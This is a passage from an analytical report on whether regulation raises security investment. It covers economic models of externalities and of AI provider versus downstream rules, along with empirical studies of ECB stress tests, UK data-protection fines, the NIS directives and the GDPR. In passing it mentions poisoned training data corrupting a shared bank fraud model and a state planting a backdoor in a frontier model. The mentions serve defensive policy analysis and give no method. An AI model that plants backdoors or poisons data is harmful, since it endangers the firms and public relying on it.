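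In this case, a tax of slightly more than 15 on unprotected firms makes investing the better choice whatever the other firm does, and once both have invested, neither has a reason to stop, even if the tax is lifted. If protection costs 150 instead of 95, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would still be better off if both invested (150 each instead of 280), but each would rather go unprotected while the other invests, which costs only 100. A rule would therefore have to stay in force permanently, and the firms that had supported it would be tempted to break it.

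The problem is worse for computer networks than for airlines, because a bomb destroys one aircraft while one compromised computer may expose all the others. With ten airlines and the same probabilities, an airline that invests alone should still be willing to pay about 82. The owner of one computer on a network of ten should pay only about 13, and that amount approaches zero as the network grows.

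Kunreuther and Heal doubt that insurance or liability would fix this. An insurer normally pays for its own client's losses regardless of who caused them, so it has no reason to reward a client for protecting others. Liability requires someone to establish where the damage started. They think an industry association could help, for instance if its members refused bags from airlines that didn't screen them. That would be a binding rule imposed by contract.

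The argument applies only to some systems with many participants. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort from "weakest link" systems, where it depends on whoever makes the least effort. If several banks pooled their payment records to train a shared fraud model, they might be close to the weakest-link case. One bank that let in poisoned records could damage the model for all of them, and the others could not prevent it by checking their own records. A bank that trains a private model on its own payments is much less exposed to other banks' security failures, so this argument gives little reason to regulate it.

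### Frontier developers and state attackers

The external loss could be largest for frontier developers. Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that market forces will not protect their models well enough. Nevo worked on the RAND report that introduced a scale of security levels for model weights, from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable states.

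Nevo accepts that AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property but gives two reasons why they will still spend too little on security. First, companies don't bear all the losses from an attack. If a foreign state planted a back door in a model for use in a war, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime, so the attack would count for almost nothing in the Gordon–Loeb calculation, though it might matter enormously to the country. Second, a developer that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't will fall behind them, so each may hold back even if all would accept a common requirement.

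Kunreuther and Heal also give the example of a visible burglar alarm, which protects one house but sends the burglar to the neighbours. A state that wants a highly capable model, and doesn't much mind whose, can likewise steal from the least protected developer. One company's heavy spending would then protect its own property without doing much for the public. This is a reason for a rule to cover all developers with similar models, and to worry about developers in countries where the rule doesn't apply.

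As evidence, Nevo cites the companies' published plans as they stood in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which would not stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to concrete measures or benchmarks for comparable models. The plans show how little the developers had promised at the time, but they don't establish what the companies spend now, because companies revise their plans and may do more than they promise.

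Nevo proposes that the US government lead a programme of research, testing and construction, including secure data centres that would cost tens of billions of dollars, so that SL5 protection is available if the country needs it. The proposal leaves open whether companies should adopt the results voluntarily, under incentives or because a law requires it. Starting with development makes sense because, according to Nevo, no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against a determined, highly capable state. Companies couldn't comply with a law that required SL5 immediately, because they can't yet buy that protection.

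### Rules for AI providers and the firms that use their models

Most firms that use AI pay for access to another company's frontier model and adapt it instead of training their own, so a regulator has to decide whether to regulate the provider or the firm adapting the model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider selling access to several competing firms. The provider invests in making its model safer, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm can add its own safety work before competing for customers.

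The model covers accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and excludes attackers and catastrophic risks. Still, its formula for how spending reduces accidents is mathematically the same as one of Gordon and Loeb's, so its results are a reasonable starting point for thinking about security.

In the model, each firm wants a certain total amount of safety, and supplies whatever the provider has not:

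k = max(0, K − P)

Here k is the firm's own investment, K is the total investment it wants, and P is the provider's contribution, measured by how much it helps the firm. If K is 100 and P is 40, each firm adds 60.

A downstream rule sets a minimum level of security for the finished system. If the market already delivers 100, a minimum of 90 changes nothing, while a minimum of 120 requires the firms and the provider to supply another 20 between them. The provider's contribution stays the same or rises, because a firm that has to meet the minimum will pay more for a model that leaves it less to do.

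An upstream rule sets a minimum contribution for the provider. If the provider must raise its contribution from 40 to 70, each firm cuts its own from 60 to 30 and the total stays at 100. Total safety rises only if the provider must contribute more than 100, at which point the firms contribute nothing. Below that level, a researcher who measured only the provider's budget could see a large effect even though total safety had not changed.

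The upstream rule may still be worthwhile. The provider's work benefits every firm at once, so with ten firms, raising its contribution by 30 units saves 300 units of duplicated effort. But the provider tends to invest less than is best for the industry because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. Tsoy finds that a moderate upstream minimum raises the industry's combined profits as long as the firms still invest something themselves.

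If the minimum is too strict, the provider leaves the market because the required investment costs more than it can recover in fees. Those fees are a share of what firms gain by using the model, and that gain is limited. A strict rule on downstream firms can have a similar effect, because they may decide they are better off without AI. Either outcome would prevent accidents with the model but would also give up its benefits.

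The displacement result assumes that the provider's work can replace the firm's, as in what Varian calls a total-effort system. This assumption is often wrong for security. If a bank builds an assistant on a provider's language model, the provider can guard the weights and train the model to resist planted instructions, but only the bank can decide which customer records the assistant may open. More work by the provider on the weights wouldn't let the bank neglect those permissions. In a case like this, a minimum requirement on the provider would probably displace less spending, but it would leave the bank's own weaknesses in place.

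Liability also works differently in Tsoy's model than in the Bank of Canada model. Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, nobody's investment changes, because the provider charges higher fees to compensate. In the Bank of Canada model, moving losses from clients to firms raises security spending from zero to the efficient level. The results seem to differ because Tsoy's firms know how much the provider has invested before they agree on a fee, so they already pay for safety, whereas clients in the Bank of Canada model can't see the security investment before they pay. For AI security, shifting liability towards the provider is therefore likely to matter most where its business customers can't examine its defences.

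Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with a well-designed audit and fines large enough that nobody breaks the rule. Kunreuther and Heal recommend "well-enforced" standards without modelling the enforcement. None of these models allows for an inspector like the one in the earlier example, who accepted €5,000 worth of documents. They show what a rule could achieve if a regulator could measure security and punish failure, a condition that is hard to meet for machine learning.

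### When the regulator sets the wrong minimum

When external losses are large, a regulator can make quite a big mistake about the right level of spending and still do some good. This matters because a common objection to binding rules is that regulators don't know the right level either. Suppose a regulator required the firm with the €30 million external loss to spend €5 million, nearly twice the best amount. The firm would be worse off, but the total cost to everyone, including the spending itself, would be about €6.8 million, compared with €7.4 million when the firm chooses for itself. In this example, any minimum up to about €5.8 million is better than no rule.

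The reply is much more convincing when applied to a uniform rule. A small firm might face the same threat but stand to lose only €1 million, with no harm to anyone else. It would do best to spend nothing extra. Forcing it to spend €2.66 million would raise its total cost from €0.5 million to about €2.7 million. A penalty equal to the external loss avoids this, since the firm would owe nothing.

A legal minimum can also apply to the wrong security control. Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2016), in *Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security*, model a firm with two linked controls, only one of which the standard covers, and show that raising the standard does not necessarily make the firm more secure. A bank could end up no safer, for example, if a rule covered its network but not its training data and it moved skilled staff from the data to the network. They also note that firms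 often use compliance to deflect liability after a breach, which makes the earlier worry about legal minimums more realistic.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a minimum can lower safety even when it measures the right thing. Like Tsoy, they model an AI provider and a specialist firm that adapts the provider's model. The two companies first agree how to share the revenue. The provider then sets a level of safety, which the specialist can raise. The table shows a simple version of this model. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 2, which the companies share equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

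| Rule | Safety from the provider | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Minimum of 0.9 on the specialist only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Minimums of 0.6 on the provider and 1.2 on the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In this example, final safety is 1.0 without a rule, and a minimum of 0.9 would lower it. The minimum guarantees that the specialist will reach 0.9 even if the provider contributes nothing, so the provider stops investing, keeps its half of the revenue and leaves the specialist to pay for everything. A minimum below 0.75 would change nothing, and one slightly above 1.0 would raise safety, so the harmful rule is one somewhat weaker than what the market already delivers.

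The last row is more encouraging. When both companies face suitable minimums, safety rises and both make more money than they did without a rule. Each would have been willing to invest more if it could trust the other to do the same, and the rule gives them that assurance.

Tsoy's model doesn't produce the backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the bargain probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their shares before the provider invests, so the provider can invest less in security without losing its share. In Tsoy's model they bargain afterwards, and a provider that has invested less gets a lower fee. A regulator worried about the backfire could therefore look at how providers and their customers write contracts. If the price is fixed before the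 customer can test the machine learning model's security, a weak rule that covers only the customer is risky, and setting a minimum for the provider as well would be safer.

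## Do rules raise security spending?

The models of binding rules give conflicting predictions about what a rule would do. Measuring a rule's actual effect requires comparing what firms spent under it with what they would have spent without it, and nobody can observe the second amount. Firms rarely publish their security budgets, and a law usually applies to a whole industry on the same day, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Lawmakers also tend to act after serious attacks, which might have frightened firms into spending more anyway.

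A few researchers have partly worked around these problems, but they all studied conventional cybersecurity. None measured ML-specific spending, so applying their results to machine learning requires extrapolation.

### A cyber stress test for Europe's largest banks

In March 2023 Andrea Enria, then chair of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, announced that the ECB would test how well banks could recover from a serious cyberattack. The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and 109 of them took part between January and July 2024. In the scenario, an attacker had compromised a bank's critical systems and the bank had to restore them from backups. Every bank answered a 395-item questionnaire. Supervisors also visited 28 of the banks and had them restore systems in a live exercise.

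The ECB set no pass mark and published no results for individual banks. It also promised that the test would not directly affect how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) each bank had to hold. But the findings went into the ECB's annual review of each bank, so a bad result could still lead to a higher capital requirement later. According to Claims Journal's *Banks Need to Prioritize Spending on Cyber Defenses, ECB Says* (2024), board member Anneli Tuominen responded to the results by telling banks to prioritise investment in cybersecurity.

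In *Disciplining digital risk*, Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) used banks' confidential reports to the ECB to compare IT security spending in 2019–2021 and 2023–2024 at 96 banks with complete records. They left out 2022 because banks reported that year's figures in early 2023, some before the announcement and some after. Average spending rose by about 45%, after adjusting for each bank's size, profitability and capital.

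The 45% figure does not show that the test caused the increase, because every bank took part, so there was no comparison group. Prices rose during these years, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine made banks more worried about attacks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets detailed computer-security requirements for financial firms, also entered into force in January 2023, two months before the ECB's announcement, and has applied since January 2025. Banks were presumably preparing for it throughout the period.

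To get closer to a causal estimate, Abidi and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed after an event that should affect one more strongly than the other. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as inflation, cancels out. Here the group that should have reacted more strongly was the "laggards", banks that had been spending less than expected given their circumstances.

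| Average IT security spending (2019–2021 = 100 for each group) | 2019–2021 | 2023–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laggards | 100 | 199.9 |
| Other banks | 100 | 114.7 |

If the laggards' spending had grown at the same rate as everyone else's, it would have reached 114.7. It reached 199.9 instead, so the extra increase was

199.9 / 114.7 − 1 = 0.74, or 74%.

Adjusting for the banks' finances and for each bank's usual level of spending raises the estimate to 81%. The average laggard spent about 53% as much as the average bank in the other group before the announcement, and about 92% as much afterwards.

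The estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 200%, so the effect was probably positive but could have been anywhere from fairly small to very large.

It also assumes parallel trends, meaning that spending in the two groups would have grown at the same rate if the ECB had never announced the test. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved together beforehand. Abidi and colleagues found no significant divergence between 2019 and 2021. This is somewhat reassuring, but with three years of data and fewer than a hundred banks, the check could easily miss a moderate difference.

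### How the laggards were chosen

Before comparing the groups, the researchers had to decide which banks were spending too little. Because a small bank with simple systems needs less security than a large one, they built a statistical model that predicted a bank's security spending from about thirty characteristics, including its size, past attacks, IT staffing, insurance and outdated systems. They ranked the banks by the gap between actual and predicted spending in 2020 and 2021, and called the lower half laggards. A bank that spent €2 million when the model predicted €3 million would probably be a laggard.

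Half the banks are laggards by definition, so the label doesn't show that a bank was spending too little. It may have been spending efficiently, and there is little evidence that laggards were less secure. Abidi and colleagues argue that laggards took longer to detect attacks, but they found no significant difference between the two groups in detection time (p = 0.80), recovery time or losses from attacks.

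Another worry is regression to the mean. A bank might spend unusually little for two years because it has just finished a large project, then return to normal without encouragement from a supervisor. In the data, this would look much like a response to the stress test.

The researchers' robustness tests don't fully remove this worry. When they compared the bottom quarter of banks with the top quarter, the estimated effect rose to about 470%. When they compared the two middle quarters, it was only 3%, indistinguishable from zero. They take this as a sign that the test led the worst underinvestors to spend more, but a return to normal would also be strongest at the extremes. The flat trend before 2023 is better evidence for their view. If the laggards' spending had only dipped temporarily in 2020 and 2021, it should have been relatively higher in 2019, and the researchers found no significant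 sign of that.

The prediction model may also have used figures from 2023 and 2024, which would make the result partly circular. *Cyber risk and bank supervision*, a summary for policymakers by Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, states that the laggard label cannot depend on what banks did later, because it uses only data from before the announcement. The full paper says the model uses data from 2019 to 2021, but it reports 464 observations, and 109 banks could supply at most 327 in three years. The model allows for each bank's own average level of spending, so if the later figures were included, a large increase after 2023 would make the same bank's earlier spending look low. Some banks would then count as laggards because they later spent more. The discrepancy may only be a mistake in the table, but the rest of the analysis depends on this step.

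The main estimate has also changed a lot. An August 2025 draft of *Disciplining Digital Risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2025) put the laggards' extra increase at 34%, significant only at the 10% level. With the same controls as the later version, the draft's figure was 43%. The average rise is 45% in both versions, so the jump to 81% seems to come mainly from a change in which banks count as laggards. The estimate comparing the bottom and top quarters rose from 98% to 470%. Neither version is a reliable basis for forecasting how much a similar test would add to a bank's budget.

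DORA could also distort the comparison between the groups if it put more pressure on laggards than on other banks. This is plausible because a legal minimum matters most to those furthest below it. Abidi and colleagues write that they know of no other event likely to have affected laggards differently, but they do not discuss DORA. Even if DORA caused part of the increase, a rule still raised spending, though through a legal requirement rather than the prospect of an examination.

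### Whether closer scrutiny made the difference

Abidi and colleagues also reported in their 2025 draft that laggards under intensive scrutiny raised their spending by a further 57%. A bank counted as under intensive scrutiny if it met at least two of three conditions: it was one of the 28 banks that supervisors examined most closely, supervisors found unusually serious weaknesses, or they raised unusually serious doubts about the data it submitted. The 57% figure therefore doesn't compare those 28 banks with the rest. Of the 48 laggards, 32 qualified as under intensive scrutiny.

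The 2026 version no longer requires a bank to be one of the 28 to count as highly scrutinised. The ECB had chosen those banks partly for their importance to the financial system, so they would have differed from other banks even without closer examination. The new version counts a bank as highly scrutinised if it was above the median for either the severity of supervisors' findings or the number of queries about its data. It estimates the laggards' response separately for each group of banks and has no direct replacement for the 57% figure.

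| Banks compared | Extra increase by laggards | Distinguishable from zero? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High scrutiny | 90% | Yes |
| Low scrutiny | 21% | No |
| More severe findings | 96% | Yes |
| Less severe findings | 80% | No |

Abidi and colleagues conclude that the prospect of a detailed examination drove the response. The figures support this less firmly than the last column suggests. Judging by the standard errors, the gap between 90% and 21% could easily be due to chance. When the researchers divided banks by the severity of findings, the two estimates were almost the same size, and the second was not statistically significant mostly because it was less precise.

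The laggards' spending began to rise in 2023, before supervisors produced the findings in 2024. The findings therefore can't have caused that first increase, although banks with weak security may have expected a difficult examination and prepared for it.

The spending figures also call for caution because they come from a questionnaire that banks fill in for their supervisor. A bank that expects questions about its security has a reason to count more of its computing costs as security costs. The ECB can challenge what banks tell it, so this reclassification probably doesn't explain all of the near doubling, but it could explain some.

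Despite these problems, this study is the best evidence available that a rule or supervisor can raise security spending. It uses actual expenditure and has a comparison group, and the change began when the theory predicts. It supports the inspection route, in which a firm spends more because it expects an inspection. It does not support the broader claim in its policy summary that uniform requirements would have burdened banks that already complied while doing too little about laggards, because it did not compare the stress test with a uniform requirement.

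The result is also weak evidence about a bank's fraud model, because a bank could double its spending on backups without checking its training data. If the training data was poisoned before the last backup, restoring that backup would bring back the poisoned records.

### Larger fines and security hiring in the UK

The next-best evidence concerns penalties. In *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum studied two changes in the powers of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK. The first, in 2015, let the ICO impose fines for breaches of the rules on electronic communications without proving that the breach had caused substantial damage or distress. The second, the Data Protection Act 2018, which implemented the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), raised the maximum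 fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The study had no data on security budgets, so it used job advertisements instead. It covered nearly all online job postings in the UK, between six and nine million a year, and counted those that asked for at least one cybersecurity skill, such as network security or protection against malware. This count is a reasonable sign of what firms wanted to buy, but a firm may not have filled the post it advertised, or may have cut its spending on software to pay for it.

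Both legal changes applied to the whole country, so Koutroumpis and colleagues compared industries. They used 5,783 cases in which the ICO had taken action against a business to work out which industries it dealt with most. They then compared the most exposed quarter of industries with the rest, within the same local labour markets. Finance and property were heavily exposed, for example, and manufacturing was not.

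In the exposed industries, the share of job advertisements asking for security skills rose by 26% in 2016–2018 and was up by 52% in 2019–2020, relative to other industries and to the period before the first change. About 1% of advertisements asked for these skills at the start, so the number per 10,000 went from roughly 100 to 126 and then to 152. In a separate analysis of about 4,000 firms, the increases were 37% and 73%.

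The second increase is more convincing than the first. Among service industries alone, which are more alike, the estimate for 2019–2020 fell to 42% but remained robust, while the estimate for 2016–2018 became less robust. The first legal change was also an unlikely reason to hire security staff, because the rules it concerned deal largely with unwanted marketing calls, texts and emails, which a company can stop without a network engineer. And the EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, so some firms were probably already preparing for much larger fines.

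Koutroumpis and colleagues measured exposure using cases up to the middle of 2018, well after the first change. An industry could therefore count as highly exposed because of how the ICO used its new powers. The exposed industries also started with a smaller share of security jobs than the others, so part of the increase might be catching up that would have happened anyway. However, demand for security skills grew at about the same pace in both groups until 2015.

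The number of fines makes the result more puzzling. In the study's data, the ICO fined about five businesses a year before the 2018 Act. Even if every fine had been the maximum of £500,000, the total would have been only £2.5 million a year across the economy. A firm that calculated its expected fine as the earlier models assume would barely have changed its budget. After 2018 the ICO imposed fewer fines and relied more on advice and one-off instructions, yet the estimated effect on hiring doubled. Firms may have reacted to the largest penalty they could imagine rather than the average one. The study can't separate this explanation from a reaction to other parts of the 2018 Act, such as the new duty to report personal data breaches to the ICO within 72 hours.

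Koutroumpis and colleagues used firms' earlier job advertisements to identify those that worked heavily with data, and found that these firms accounted for the increase. Firms that used little data showed no significant change. The contrast was slightly stronger when the researchers defined data use only by skills such as artificial intelligence, big data and data mining. Firms building models were therefore among those that responded most to the threat of fines. But they advertised for conventional security skills, which would not help a bank notice an attempt to poison its fraud model.

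The extra hiring lowered the rate at which new firms entered the exposed industries by up to 12% and raised the rate at which firms closed by up to 13%. Firms with plenty of cash increased their hiring much more than firms without it. If security specialists are expensive for ordinary companies, small firms will probably find it even harder to afford people who can attack and defend machine learning models.

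### Disclosure and the cost of raising money

A rule can also require firms to tell investors what they do about security, which could raise spending if investors rewarded firms that spent more. Havakhor, Rahman and Zhang (2026), in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital*, looked for such a reward among 1,933 listed American companies between 2006 and 2018. They found at least one statement about investment in cybersecurity in the annual reports of 814 of the companies.

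The researchers then compared each company's cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders demand for providing money. A well-run company might both disclose more and borrow more cheaply, which would make a simple comparison misleading. The researchers therefore used letters in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, comments on companies' filings. A letter can lead a company to disclose more for reasons that have little to do with how risky it is. It might also improve the whole report and not just the part about security, so the researchers controlled for the general quality of each company's disclosures.

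Researchers found that disclosing security investment reduced the cost of both debt and equity. The reduction was larger when more financial analysts followed the company, when its disclosure used less standard wording, and when it had invested more in security.

For a large company, even a small reduction could matter. If a firm has €1 billion of capital and disclosure lowers its cost by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves €1 million a year. This would almost pay for the €1.08 million security budget in the earlier Gordon–Loeb example. (The tenth of a point is only an illustration.)

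But the study tests whether disclosure makes capital cheaper, with security investment strengthening that effect, not whether a disclosure rule makes firms invest more. The companies also had considerable choice about what to say. The SEC issued guidance in 2011 and 2018, but its rules requiring companies to describe how they manage cyber risk came in 2023, after the study's data end. Once every company has to make a statement, lawyers are likely to settle on similar wording, the kind investors rewarded least. The main sample also excludes banks and insurers, so the results don't directly cover the bank with the fraud model.

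There is therefore causal evidence that telling investors about security lowers a company's cost of capital. It is still an assumption that cheaper capital leads companies to spend more on security.

### What the NIS directives require

The remaining evidence concerns legal minimums for whole groups of industries, the kind of rule lawmakers use most. In 2016, the EU adopted its first directive on the security of network and information systems (NIS). It required providers of essential services, in sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health, and some digital services to take appropriate security measures and report serious incidents. National governments decided which organisations counted as essential, so similar companies could face different duties in different countries.

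NIS2, which the EU adopted in December 2022, replaced it and extended the rules to more sectors and to most medium-sized and large organisations in them. Every organisation covered must deal with a list of areas that includes incident handling, backups and the security of suppliers. The directive also makes senior managers responsible for approving the measures and allows much larger fines. Governments had until October 2024 to pass the national laws that put it into effect, and most missed the deadline. NIS2 covers an organisation's computer systems generally and sets no separate requirements for machine learning.

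ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveys organisations each year about how these laws affect their spending. The latest edition appears to be *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), which draws on telephone interviews with 1,080 professionals, mostly senior managers responsible for computing or security. The interviews took place between May and August 2025, and 83% of the organisations were large enterprises.

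When asked what had driven their security investment in 2024, 70% of organisations named compliance with laws such as NIS2 and DORA. The next most common answer got 42%. Respondents could give several answers and gave about two and a half on average, so compliance was one of the main reasons at 70% of organisations but didn't necessarily account for 70% of the money.

In ENISA's 2022 edition, threats ranked just above the directive as a reason to invest. The law's later move ahead of threats, as NIS2 approached, may be partly due to how the survey was worded. ENISA changes some of its questions each year, and the 2025 answer combined several laws, which would tend to make it more popular than an answer that mentioned only one directive.

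### Why the budgets barely moved

If compliance was such a strong motive, one might expect budgets to have grown. The survey's spending figures show hardly any growth in 2024.

| Year | Median IT budget (€m) | Median security budget (€m) | Median security share of IT budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 30 | 2.0 | 7.7% |
| 2021 | 10 | 0.6 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 10 | 0.7 | 7.1% |
| 2023 | 15 | 1.4 | 9.0% |
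| 2024 | 20 | 1.5 | 9.0% |

The median security budget rose from €1.4 million to €1.5 million, and its share of IT spending stayed at 9%. Several explanations could reconcile these figures with the 70%. Firms may have moved money from other security work to whatever NIS2 required. They may have described spending they had already planned as compliance, since security managers have good reason to mention a law when they ask the board for money. Or budgets might have fallen without the law. A survey of motives can't be used to distinguish these explanations because it doesn't cover what firms would have spent without the law, and most firms probably couldn't say.

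Timing may also explain part of it. Governments were supposed to have national laws in place by October 2024, so most organisations set their 2024 budgets before NIS2 applied to them. Firms that prepared early would have increased their spending in 2023, when the median doubled from €0.7 million to €1.4 million.

That doubling is not strong evidence for the directive, because ENISA interviews a different set of organisations each year. Philippou and colleagues warn that changes in the sample may influence the results, and the effect can be large. Between 2020 and 2021, the median security budget in the survey fell by 70%, from €2 million to €0.6 million, while the median IT budget fell by two thirds. ENISA probably interviewed smaller organisations in 2021, since European organisations would not have cut their security spending by 70% during a pandemic that had sent their staff to work from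 home.

The same may have happened in reverse in 2023. The median IT budget in the sample rose by half that year, from €10 million to €15 million, and security's share of IT spending rose by about a quarter, from 7.1% to 9%. Together, these changes imply an increase of about 90% in security spending, close to the doubling, though medians don't multiply exactly. By this rough estimate, more than half of the increase came from larger IT budgets, which could reflect real growth or larger organisations in the survey.

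The rise in security's share is harder to explain by size alone and may be a real response to NIS2. But the survey's coverage also changed. ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2*, which introduces the edition with the 2023 figures, describes its respondents as organisations in scope of NIS2, a wider group than the first directive covered. It isn't possible to tell from the published medians how much the share would have risen if ENISA had surveyed the same organisations in both years.

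Security staff made up 10.6% of IT staff in the 2025 edition, the lowest share ENISA has recorded. With total budgets roughly flat, Philippou and colleagues infer that organisations are putting more money into technology and outside services and less into expanding their own teams. They attribute this partly to a shortage of qualified people. The shift could be a problem for machine learning, because adversarial testing depends on people who understand how the organisation uses its models, and that understanding is harder to buy than a firewall.

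The survey's results for banks show that stated motives can be unreliable. Banks cited compliance about as often as the other drivers. Philippou and colleagues suggest that banks have absorbed regulation into everyday practice. Yet the best evidence that supervision raises spending, from Abidi and colleagues, also comes from banks. A manager who has worked under supervision for years may see a security measure as ordinary good practice, even if the bank would never have paid for it without the supervisor. In a newly regulated industry, a manager may instead credit the law with spending that would have happened anyway.

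Evidence on pressure from customers has the same weakness. In the 2025 edition, 63% of organisations said they require suppliers to follow security standards and hold certificates, and 48% said they put security requirements into contracts. These figures cover only what buyers say they demand. Testing whether the demands raise spending would require comparing suppliers' budgets before and after the contracts changed, preferably alongside the budgets of similar suppliers whose customers made no such demands.

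## Does spending driven by compliance prevent breaches?

A larger security budget is worth having only if it prevents attacks or limits their damage. There is less evidence on this than on spending, and it too comes entirely from conventional cybersecurity.

### Why better-protected firms report more attacks

Comparing breaches at firms with a lot of security and firms with little usually gives the wrong answer about whether security prevents them, because many firms buy security after an attack. Suppose that 100 similar firms have no defences, attackers hit 30 of them in January, and those 30 buy a defence in February. If a December survey asks about current defences and attacks in the past year, every protected firm will report an attack and no unprotected firm will. The defence will seem to cause attacks even if it has worked perfectly since February. Firms that expect to be targets also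 buy more security, which distorts the comparison in the same direction.

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, reviews two earlier studies of American hospitals that show how much the timing of security investment matters. Angst and colleagues found that hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. Kwon and Johnson separated investments made before a breach from those made afterwards, and found that hospitals that had invested beforehand were less likely to suffer a later one.

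### What a survey of Israeli firms found

Gandal and colleagues tried to solve the timing problem with an official survey of Israeli businesses, which ran from July 2020 to March 2021. Firms were required to answer, and 2,020 of 2,500 did. They reported which of 20 security measures they used and whether they had needed to handle a cyberattack in the past 12 months. The researchers studied the 993 firms that knew about security guidance published by Israel's National Cyber Directorate in June 2017. Of these, 46% had handled an attack.

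Gandal and colleagues addressed this problem with an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much security a firm has but does not otherwise affect its chance of being attacked. A lottery for free security software would be ideal, because researchers could compare winners with losers and ignore the other reasons that firms buy security. Gandal and colleagues had no lottery, so they used whether firms said they had fully implemented the 2017 guidance. The 384 firms that said yes had probably adopted their security measures well before the attacks that the survey counted.

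The calculation has three steps, each adjusted for firms' size, industry and use of the internet:

1. Firms that had implemented the guidance used 1.24 more measures than the others.
2. They were also about 5.8 percentage points less likely to have handled an attack (a figure implied by the published estimates).
3. If the extra measures explain the whole difference, each one lowers the chance of an attack by 5.8 / 1.24 = 4.7 points.

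The researchers repeated this for six basic measures: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, encryption, and software that the manufacturer still supports. The table compares both results with those from the ordinary method. The ranges come from the study's standard errors.

| Change in a firm's security | Ordinary comparison | With the instrument | 95% range with the instrument |
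| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One more measure out of 20 | +2.3 points | −4.7 points | −10.2 to +0.8 |
| All six basic measures | +9.5 points | −37.9 points | −81 to +5 |

For the riskiest firms (large, high-revenue firms that use cloud services and sell online), having all six basic measures reduced the estimated chance of an attack from 80% to 42%. This estimate is very imprecise (p = 0.09). It also comes from the same 5.8-point difference as the first result, so it does not independently confirm that result.

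A bigger worry is that the instrument may not be valid. Gandal and colleagues treat implementing the guidance as a sign of vigilance, and assume that vigilance helps only by leading firms to adopt more of the listed measures. But a vigilant firm may also configure its firewall properly and look into odd alerts, which the survey would miss because it recorded only a yes or no for each measure. The estimated effect of the listed measures would then include the benefits of this extra care.

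Among firms with all six basic measures, 47% of those that had implemented the guidance had handled an attack, compared with 65% of those that hadn't. Gandal and colleagues think many firms in the second group bought their measures after an attack. But the same gap would appear if the measures worked better at careful firms. In that case, a law that made careless firms adopt them would achieve much less than the headline result suggests.

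Some errors could make the measures look less effective than they are. A few firms may have implemented the guidance because of an attack, and the researchers' diagnostic test suggests that this would bias their estimate towards zero. The survey also counted attempted attacks that security staff had to deal with, so a firm that got better at noticing attempts could report more of them. Only about 10% of the firms that had handled an attack reported any harm, which was too few for the researchers to study losses.

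The study is therefore moderately good evidence that basic security works. It is weaker evidence that requiring firms to adopt it works, because it compares firms that chose to follow guidance with firms that didn't. The survey also left out finance, so it doesn't cover the bank with the fraud model, and none of the six basic measures is aimed at data poisoning.

### Fewer reported breaches after the GDPR

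The GDPR is mandatory, including for American companies that handle data about people in the EU. Motoki and Pinto (2025) found in *Regulating data* that US firms exposed to the law reported fewer data breaches after enforcement began in 2018. The same firms lost between 0.7% and 1.1% of their market value, so investors seem to have expected the law to be expensive.

A fall in reported breaches can mean that fewer breaches occurred or that firms reported a smaller share of them. Suppose firms suffer 100 breaches a year and report 60, and the number of reports then falls to 48. Breaches may have fallen by a fifth, to 80, or firms may still suffer 100 but report only 48% of them.

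The GDPR's 72-hour notification duty, backed by fines, should increase reporting, but the law also made announcing a breach more damaging. According to the University of East Anglia, a breach was associated with a fall of up to 5.3% over five days in the share price of a firm covered by the GDPR, compared with firms outside the law. A manager who is unsure whether an incident counts as a breach therefore has more reason to decide that it doesn't. The share-price result rests on only 62 breaches, and when announcements are this rare, a few unreported breaches could make security appear to have improved.

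The true fall in breaches was larger than the reported one if the duty to report had the stronger effect, but if the fear of announcing a breach did, some or all of the reported fall didn't happen. A better test would use breaches that outsiders uncover, for example when stolen records appear for sale, because the firm can't choose whether to report those.

Firms may also have had less data to steal. Liu (2024), in *Value of Data to U.S. Public Firms*, studied 2,371 companies over seven years and used the size of a company's legal department to judge how strongly the GDPR would affect it. The more affected companies cut their data processing by 11% relative to the others, and their sales fell by 1.2%. Customers are safer if a company no longer holds their records, so this would be a benefit of the law, but it would be little evidence of whether security spending works. Holding less data also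 has a particular drawback in machine learning, since a bank that deletes old transactions to limit what a thief could steal has less data for training its fraud model.

### Rules that set standards and rules that require disclosure

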